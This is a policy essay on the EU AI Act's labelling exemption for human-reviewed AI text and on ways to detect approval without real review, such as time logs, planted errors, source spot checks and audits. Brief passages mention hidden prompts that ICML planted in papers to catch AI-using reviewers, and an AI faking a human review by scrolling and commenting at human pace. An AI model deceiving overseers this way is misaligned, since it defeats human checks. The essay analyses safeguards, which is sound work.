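The Commission also added that the exemption no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change after an editor signs off. For example, an editor might approve an article about a diabetes drug, and an AI system might then shorten it for the site's mobile app and drop a warning about side effects. The publisher could leave the approved article unlabelled but would have to label the short version.

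This rule is sensible because reviewers can vouch only for the text they saw. The late change to the paragraph on side effects in the Study 329 report shows the risk. It is less clear which changes end the exemption. The Commission first refers to any AI tool that modifies, supplements or reformulates an approved text, but then limits the loss of the exemption to "substantive" interventions. Adjusting line breaks presumably would not end the exemption, but writing a new headline might. Reviewing the changed version should restore it, since the Commission accepts AI-supported translations that a human has reviewed.

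### Responsibility without a named reviewer

Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including its review. This can be an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company. The ICMJE requires a paper to have human authors who take responsibility for it, but the AI Act allows a company to take responsibility for an article without naming any human who read it.

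The Commission wants the responsible party's identity and contact details to be easy to find, for instance in a website's terms and conditions. The draft asked for the details of a person or company, and the final version also accepts a "function", such as a job title. Even the final version may ask for more than the Act does. Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI transparency in European news media* (2026), the plan for a study of how newsrooms apply the rule, notes that the Act does not appear to require outlets to identify their responsible editor publicly. Contact details help a reader complain about an error, but they are less useful for finding out how it got past review unless the company knows who reviewed the article.

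### From approval logs to a general policy

Whether the company knows depends on its records, and within six months the EU considerably reduced the records it expects. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, written by six independent experts (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues), sets out what publishers can promise to do to show that they comply. The Code went through two drafts before its publication in June 2026.

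| Version | Records of review |
|---|---|
| First draft, December 2025 | A log with the reviewer's identity, the approval date and a reference to the final text |
| Second draft, March 2026 | "Minimal documentation" demonstrating that texts had undergone review |
| Final Code, June 2026 | A general policy, with no need to document the review of individual texts |

The law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) described the logs in the first draft. The Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists objected to them in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), arguing that such records would allow indirect government oversight of editorial decisions. The unions wanted authorities to presume that media outlets legally responsible for their content also exercise editorial control.

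Commitment 4 of the final Code gives them much of what they asked for. Media companies subject to editorial standards and media regulation may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must have a policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for reviewing texts before publication. Recording more about each review is optional.

The unions' fear is reasonable in countries where the government pressures the press, although an approval date and a version number would reveal little about a newspaper's sources. Their argument is much weaker for companies outside the news business. The unions wrote that editorial media need less regulation than "other actors", yet the final Code also excuses those other actors from keeping records of individual reviews. A supplement seller that publishes AI-written health advice can therefore sign the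 Code and keep no record that anyone read a particular article.

### Which parts are binding

The Commission states that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The court could therefore reject the guidelines' fact-checking minimum or their rule on changes after approval. Until it rules, national authorities will probably follow the guidelines, since the Commission wrote them partly for that purpose.

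Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a publisher has complied with the Act. Publishers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply, and the Commission warns that authorities will probably ask them for more detailed information. Authorities will focus on whether signatories have followed the Code.

Under the guidelines, having an editorial policy does not prove that anyone reviewed a text, but a policy is most of what Commitment 4 requires. An inspector who checked only for compliance with the Code could therefore approve a signatory that has an excellent policy but whose editors review texts carelessly.

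The Code's definitions are also looser than the Act. They define text that needs a label as text that nobody has reviewed and for which nobody is editorially responsible. Read literally, they do not require a label on an unreviewed article if a company accepts responsibility for it. The Act does require one, because its exemption applies only when there is both review and editorial responsibility.

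### A health-news site with two editors

Suppose a health-news site publishes 200 AI-written articles a day and employs two editors to approve them. If each editor works eight hours without a break, they have an average of 4.8 minutes per article. If the site publishes seven days a week and each editor works five, the average drops to 3.4 minutes.

An editor who has 4.8 minutes for a 600-word article and reads 200 words a minute spends three minutes reading, which leaves 108 seconds for checking. If the article makes ten factual claims about a drug trial, the editor has about 11 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to find the trial report, let alone read it. The site would struggle to qualify for the exemption on most of its articles, even though no rule sets a minimum review time.

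Other facts could change the answer in either direction:

- The 200 articles might be 20 stories in ten regional versions. The editors would then have 48 minutes per story, but if an AI system wrote the versions after they approved the story, they would also have to check each version for substantive changes.
- Editors who know how to read a medical study may have the "relevant knowledge" the Commission asks for. Editors who have only covered sport probably do not.
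- It matters whether the editors open the sources, and whether they ever reject an article or correct a claim in it. Changes to style prove little.
- If the software publishes an article automatically when nobody has looked at it within ten minutes, the editors do not control publication in practice.
- The site might pay outside doctors to review some articles. It could also use an AI fact-checker to point the editors to doubtful claims, but the program's approval would not count as review.

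Editorial responsibility is the easy part, because the company that owns the site can hold it.

The site can choose which articles to review and which to label. If a proper check takes half an hour, the two editors can review 32 articles a day and the site can label the other 168. Reviewing all 200 would take 100 hours of work a day, or 13 editors.

### The arguments for and against the exemption

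Press publishers want labels on synthetic content so that readers can tell it from professional journalism. But the magazine and newspaper associations EMMA and ENPA (2025) said the labels should not stop newsrooms from using AI when a human duly reviews the final product and someone is legally or editorially responsible for it. In a letter mostly about deepfakes, European broadcasters likewise pointed to the strict editorial standards they already follow (European Broadcasting Union [EBU], 2026).

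There is a good argument for the exemption. If a competent editor has checked an article and the publisher takes responsibility for it, readers have much the same protection as with an article by a staff writer. A label might lead them to assume that nobody had checked it. The exemption also encourages review, because publishers would have less reason to pay for editors if they had to label every AI-assisted article.

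*AI-generated journalism*, an article on news organisations that produce text with AI, argues that Article 50 risks doing too little to protect readers from manipulation or help them protect themselves. The Code offers some support for this view, since it describes the label as information about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Review can make an article more trustworthy but does not change its origin, so readers who care about origin still lose that information when a careful publisher omits the label.

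The exemption seems fair when the review is real, because most readers probably care more about whether health advice is right than about who drafted it. But readers cannot tell whether the review was real. An article without a label may have been written by a person, fall outside the rule, qualify for the exemption or break the law. Publishers could avoid this ambiguity by labelling reviewed articles anyway and stating who checked them, but the Act gives them no reason to.

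### Enforcement so far

National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce the rule against most publishers. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies. When setting a fine, authorities must consider how serious the violation was and whether it was deliberate.

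If the health-news site had a turnover of €2 million, a fine could not exceed €60,000 (3%). A site that expected labels to cost it more than 3% of its revenue every year might therefore prefer to risk a fine, especially if it thought an authority was unlikely to find out.

Enforcement has started slowly. Denmark had still not named its national supervisor four days after the rule took effect, according to the newspaper B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). By early December, no authority appeared to have announced a fine or a case against a publisher under Article 50.

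Readers will often struggle to find grounds for a complaint. The Act also requires AI companies to mark their systems' output so that software can detect it, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. That day, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reported that the companies were struggling to let people check whether a text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, was "disappointed" that the public had no effective detector. The Code lets AI companies restrict detectors for ordinary text to verified experts, because hidden marks are less reliable in shorter passages.

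Even a perfect detector could show only that AI had produced a text, not whether an editor had checked it. The Media and Journalism Research Center will therefore not judge whether any outlet complies. It is starting with a small group of outlets in Hungary, Romania and Germany, and plans to compare what each publishes about its editorial checks with what its journalists say in surveys and interviews. It will report the journalists' answers as the newsrooms' own accounts, without independently verifying them.

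## Ways to detect and prevent approval without review

An EU inspector who asks whether an editor examined an unlabelled article may find only a general policy. Journals, hospitals and courts must also judge from limited evidence whether the person who signed off on a work checked it first. They can look for traces in the text or in records of the work, or test the reviewer. People can game all of these methods, so it matters whether cheating takes less effort than an honest review.

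### Wikipedia's rule on unreviewed AI pages

In August 2025 the volunteers who edit English Wikipedia adopted a rule, known as G15, that lets administrators delete some AI-generated pages without the usual week of discussion. As Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* explained it, the rule covered pages that only a language model could plausibly have produced and that had presumably had no reasonable human review. Nobody can watch a stranger review a page, so administrators had to infer the lack of review from the page itself. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing limited them to three objective signs, for which Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives examples:

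- The page contains words meant for the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on".
- It cites works that do not exist.
- It cites real works that have nothing to do with the subject, such as beetle research in an article on computer science.

A chatbot's greeting left in a page is strong evidence that nobody reviewed the text carefully, because an attentive reader would have deleted the greeting. The advice page lists many weaker signs, including inflated claims of importance and frequent use of words such as "pivotal", but these do not justify speedy deletion on their own because people write that way too.

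Anyone can remove the greeting in seconds. According to the advice page, editors should not treat the signs as the problem to fix, because removing them makes a page's false claims harder to find. Since September 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has also warned people who paste text containing a chatbot's metadata, but someone who retypes the text would presumably get no warning.

Irrelevant references are harder to remove, although they do not always come from AI. In *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited*, an opinion piece for Wikipedia's community newspaper, Polygnotus described searching Wikipedia for the titles of the first 1,000 papers in the PubMed database. The search found hundreds of articles that cited papers with no plausible connection to them, such as a study of the sedative lorazepam in an article about a fish. Polygnotus blamed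 ChatGPT, but a reader then checked one of the citations and found that someone had added it in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out.

Another commenter had long suspected that some pages deleted under G15 for nonsense sources were not AI-written, and asked whether it mattered. It matters a great deal to an editor accused of using AI, but little to a reader, because nobody had checked the source in either case.

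Wikipedia's rules have since shifted from whether anyone reviewed a page to whether AI generated it. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that editors overwhelmingly backed a ban on AI-generated content in new and existing articles. They may still use AI to suggest refinements to their own writing if a human reviews the suggestions. By October 2026, the title of G15 had changed from "LLM-generated pages without human review" to "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages". Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* once limited the rule to pages with "no plausible human review", but a later version omits that condition. It is easier to establish whether AI generated a page than whether a human reviewed it, but a rule based on origin makes no exception for someone who generated a page and then checked every source. The EU's exemption does allow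 for such review, which makes it harder to enforce.

Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content covers people who have added a lot of AI text. Once the community has established that someone has a history of AI use, and certain other conditions are met, volunteers may undo edits that fit the same pattern without examining each one. Anyone may restore an edit, but must first check the content against its sources and take responsibility for it. Volunteers will remove some accurate text this way, but the person who wants the text published now has to check it, which seems fairer than leaving that work to volunteers who never asked for the text.

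### Text detectors and innocent writers

Software for detecting AI writing makes too many mistakes to be conclusive. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing warns that detectors can fail when someone paraphrases the text or uses a newer model, and it does not accept a high detector score as grounds for speedy deletion. People are often worse than the software. The page cites a 2025 study of German theses in which readers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, when guessing would have got about half right.

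Some people are much better at it. In another study on the advice page, a group of expert readers identified 90% of AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged 3.3% of human-written ones. Suppose readers that good examine 1,000 papers, of which 50 are AI-written. They would catch 45 but also wrongly flag about 31 of the 950 human-written papers, so about two in five of the papers they flagged would be human-written.

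Even a correct accusation of AI use may not show that someone failed to review the work. The machine learning conference ICML barred some of its 2026 peer reviewers from using AI and put hidden prompts in papers to catch those who did. It then rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to break the rule. Ye objects that a reviewer might have taken a criticism from an AI system, assessed it independently and been able to defend it. The conference was entitled to enforce a rule its reviewers knew about, but the hidden prompts could not show which reviewers had failed to read the paper.

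### Signing speed

Records of how fast someone worked can be much better evidence, especially when the pace made review impossible. In 2010 it emerged that employees of large US mortgage companies had been signing thousands of foreclosure affidavits without checking them, a practice that became known as robo-signing. Courts relied on these affidavits to establish that a borrower had defaulted and how much they owed. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. That leaves about one minute for each document in a month of 21 eight-hour days, even if he did nothing else.

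Lenders said that the information in the affidavits was mostly accurate. Even if it was, courts ask for a witness with personal knowledge because that person could notice errors.

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that software at the health insurer Cigna picked out claims in which the treatment did not match a list of approved treatments for the diagnosis, and company doctors signed the denials. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the software sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests and treatments.

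Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, although a doctor might not need long to confirm a simple mismatch. The doctors could hardly have caught the software's errors, so their signatures added almost nothing to its decision.

At 240 words a minute, a 6,000-word paper takes 25 minutes to read. If the log shows that an author had the file open for only four minutes before approving it, they had time to read about 960 words. Even someone who reads 50% faster would need almost 17 minutes for the whole paper. The author therefore couldn't have read it in full in that session, but they may have printed it or read an identical draft the week before. An investigator should ask about that before drawing a conclusion.

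Time logs can expose impossibly short reviews, but they are poor evidence of a good one. A 40-minute log does not prove that the author read the paper, because they may have left it open while doing something else. Even if they read every word, that would leave only 15 of the 40 minutes for checking the data and references.

### Edits and recorded drafts

Draft histories show what a reviewer changed, but a careful reviewer may leave a good draft unchanged. Comparing Merck's drafts with its published papers therefore could not distinguish careful agreement from indifference. Edits don't prove careful review either, since several doctors in the patient-message experiment edited a draft without correcting its dangerous error.

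A long run of drafts approved unchanged is stronger evidence of inadequate review than a single one. Suppose separate checks show that one draft in ten contains a serious error. If an editor approves one draft unchanged, that means little, because nine out of ten contain no serious error. If the editor approves 50 in a row unchanged, the chance that none contained a serious error is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The editor has almost certainly missed something, although perhaps through lack of skill rather than lack of effort.

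Some tools record writing as it happens. Grammarly Authorship, for example, tracks which parts of a document someone typed, pasted or generated with AI. Binkyte and colleagues propose using hashes to protect the AI logs they want researchers to keep. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If an author gives a journal the hash of a log at submission, the journal can later check whether anyone has altered the log.

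But a hash cannot show that the log was accurate to begin with. AI systems can now operate ordinary software, so one could open a manuscript, scroll through it at a human pace, fix a few commas and leave thoughtful comments. Faking a review this way might take less effort than doing one. Records held by a third party are harder to fake. For instance, if a trial's data are stored on a university server, the server's access log can show whether an author's account ever opened them, although the author could have let someone else use the account.

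Recording also reduces privacy. Ye warns that detailed records can turn into surveillance or encourage simplistic judgments about effort, and that workers may respond by moving to private tools. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists were reluctant to discuss their use of AI because colleagues might see it as laziness. Records can also expose confidential material. Binkyte and colleagues point out that security researchers may handle unpublished software flaws, and in their own example they replaced the AI transcripts with hashes. This protects the content but prevents outsiders from reading what the AI system contributed.

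A publisher could reduce these drawbacks by recording only the reviewer's name, the version they approved, the time they spent and the sources they opened, rather than every keystroke. These records would still expose most reviews that could not have happened as claimed. The publisher could keep them itself and open them only when someone disputes an article.

### Planted errors

A planted-error test directly measures whether a reviewer finds mistakes, while the other records give only indirect evidence. Someone puts known errors into a draft, sends it through the usual review and counts how many the reviewer catches. Airports routinely test screeners this way, using software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

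In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues reported an experiment in which they put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *BMJ*, who commented on an average of two. The reviewers were volunteers with no access to the underlying data, so a signatory who has the data ought to do better. The result still suggests that a conscientious person can miss most of the problems in a paper, so finding few planted weaknesses does not prove negligence.

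Small tests also give imprecise scores. If a reviewer catches 6 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 30%, but true rates from about 15% to 52% fit the result reasonably well (the 95% interval). A colleague who caught 9 of 20 might be no better. With 60 catches out of 200, the estimate would still be 30%, but the interval would narrow to between 24% and 37%. A publisher could reach 200 by pooling ten editors' results, which would be enough to judge its review process but not to rank the editors. A short test can still identify someone who is not reviewing at all, because a reviewer who catches none of 20 probably has a true rate below about 16%.

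The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If the reviewer who caught 30% of the planted errors also found three real ones, the draft probably contained about ten, and about seven remain. This assumes that the real errors were as easy to find as the planted ones, which may well be false. A wrong dose is easier to plant than a missing study or a misguided experiment, and a test made up of wrong doses would overstate how many of the real errors a reviewer who checks only numbers would catch.

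Reviewers may game the test by warning each other or by learning what planted errors usually look like. Varying the errors and keeping the list from reviewers makes this harder. A reviewer might also run the draft through an AI checker and correct whatever it flags. This would be only partly cheating, since the checker would also catch some real errors, but the score would then measure the checker rather than the reviewer.

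The person running the test must make sure no planted error reaches the public. The publishing system should block the draft until someone has removed every planted error, including those the reviewer missed. For messages to patients, it would be safer to plant errors in replies to invented patients than to real ones.

### Random source checks

An editor can pick some of a paper's references at random, look them up, and read enough of each to see whether it supports the claim it is cited for. This check needs no planted errors and no cooperation from the author. Random selection matters because an author who could predict the choice would check only those references.

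Suppose 5% of the references in a long list are false. An editor who checks ten at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one false reference, because the chance that all ten are sound is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Checking 30 raises the chance of finding one to about 79%.

An editor who checks a few references is more likely to find a false one if the list is short, because the checks cover a larger share of it. If a paper has 40 references and two are false, checking 10 at random finds at least one false reference 44% of the time, and checking 30 finds at least one 94% of the time.

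A clean spot check is weaker reassurance than it may seem. If an editor checks 30 references from a long list and all are sound, up to 10% of the list could still plausibly be false. If the editor checks only ten, up to 26% could be.

To save effort, editors can have a program check that every reference exists and have people check a random sample to see whether the sources support the claims. An author can pass the program's check by citing real works, but to pass the human check, they would have to make sure that the sources support the claims, which is the work the check is meant to ensure. Few other methods have this advantage. But the human check covers only what the author cited, so it would not have found the deaths missing from Merck's ADVANTAGE paper.

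### Questioning the signatory

Lawyers established what Stephan had done by questioning him under oath. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose gentler questioning for AI companies, where AI systems write most of the new code. Independent auditors would study a piece of work without warning the people responsible, then call them to something like a thesis defence. The notice would be too short for them to learn what they should already have known. The session might last up to 90 minutes, and staff could use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or produce answers.

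The auditors would ask what the work does, why its designers made the choices they did and how it can fail. At least one person would have to give an adequate answer for each important part, but no single person would have to answer everything. If nobody could answer for a part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until someone filled the gap. Repeated failures would bring tougher restrictions on the unit, but a failure would not count against anyone in a performance review.

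Journals could adapt this easily. An editor handling Merck's trial 078 paper could have asked its outside authors why they called the drug "generally well tolerated" when about twice as many patients had died on it as on the placebo. A good answer might have persuaded the editor, who would otherwise have held up the paper.

A signatory can prepare for such questions within minutes by having a chatbot summarise the paper and suggest what might be asked. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors depart from their agenda to expose rehearsed answers, and would require staff to say when an answer rests on something they learned after the work was approved. Asking a signatory to open the data and show where a figure came from should also help, because someone who has checked the figure can usually do this and someone who has only studied the paper cannot.

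Oral examinations unfairly favor confident speakers. Bodkin and colleagues ask auditors to allow for anxiety, disability and lack of fluency in the language, and to repeat answers back so that speakers can correct misunderstandings. An author could also answer some questions in writing, but an AI system could write those answers.

Audits take a lot of time, so companies would examine only a sample of their work. If staff would fail an audit on a quarter of that work, nine random audits would have a 90% chance of exposing at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, the same chance would require 45 audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose these audits but don't report a trial of them, so nobody yet knows how well they would work. The researchers also cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, so the prospect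 of an audit might improve even reviews that are never audited.

### Workload limits and the company that doubled its output

Cigna's doctors could not have passed such an examination on 300,000 claims, however diligent they were. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking that many claims takes 25,000 hours, or about 74 doctors working full time for two months. A workload limit uses this kind of calculation to cap approvals at the number staff have time to review.

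Some evidence suggests that a heavier load does not always lead to worse results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

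| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, so most of the extra pull requests were approved without a comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, however. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes.

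These results show that output per reviewer can rise without more visible failures. The AI-written code may have been good enough to need little correction, or the automated reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. Silent approval is therefore weak evidence of harm. But He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects and that their study cannot rule out a loss of quality. Developers reverse a change only after someone has noticed a problem.

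That limitation is more serious for publications. Faulty code may crash within a day, whereas a false sentence in a review article can go unnoticed for decades. The closest equivalent to a reversal is a retraction, and the Monsanto review was retracted only after 25 years. If a publisher doubled its editors' workload, a year without retractions would not show that all was well. The publisher could detect problems much sooner by planting errors and checking sources at random, both before and after the change.

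AI reviewers do not necessarily relieve human ones. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no support for the claim that using AI for review removes the difficulty of keeping up, although this may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. A limit based on how long it takes to review a colleague's work may therefore be too generous for AI drafts.

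A limit gives reviewers time but doesn't ensure that they use it. Managers can evade it by adding names to the list of approvers, and reviewers can evade it by clicking through their quota early and leaving the last file open. He and his colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much humans review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. Publishers could do the same and label the articles that no human has checked.

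### Penalties

A penalty deters careless approval only if there is a reasonable chance of getting caught. If a journal checks one paper in ten and looks up ten references in each, an author whose long reference list is 5% false has about a 4% chance of exposure. If the author saves three hours by not checking the references, the penalty would have to be equivalent to losing more than 75 hours of work to outweigh the time saved. arXiv's one-year ban is probably that severe. If the journal instead checked 30 references in every paper, the chance of exposure would rise to 79%, and a penalty equivalent to losing four hours would be enough.

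More checking is usually better than harsher punishment, because harsh penalties also fall on careful people. An author who checks everything may still misread one source in a hundred, and an editor who checks 30 random sources from a long list would find at least one mistake about 26% of the time. The editor should ask about a misread source before punishing anyone. An invented reference is different because nobody can have consulted it. Prompt admission should also count in an author's favour, as it does in court.

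Ye wants people to be able to disclose and repair AI-shaped work without an automatic penalty. Bodkin and colleagues similarly want the consequences of a failed audit to fall on the work and the unit, not on the employee who admits to not understanding something. This makes sense for a first failure, because people who expect punishment will hide what they do not know, but it is too lenient for someone who has repeatedly attested to checking work they never opened.

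Penalties should also apply to whoever set the pace of approvals. In 2012 the five largest US mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses. If the authorities had punished only the employees who signed, the companies could have hired others to sign affidavits at the same pace.
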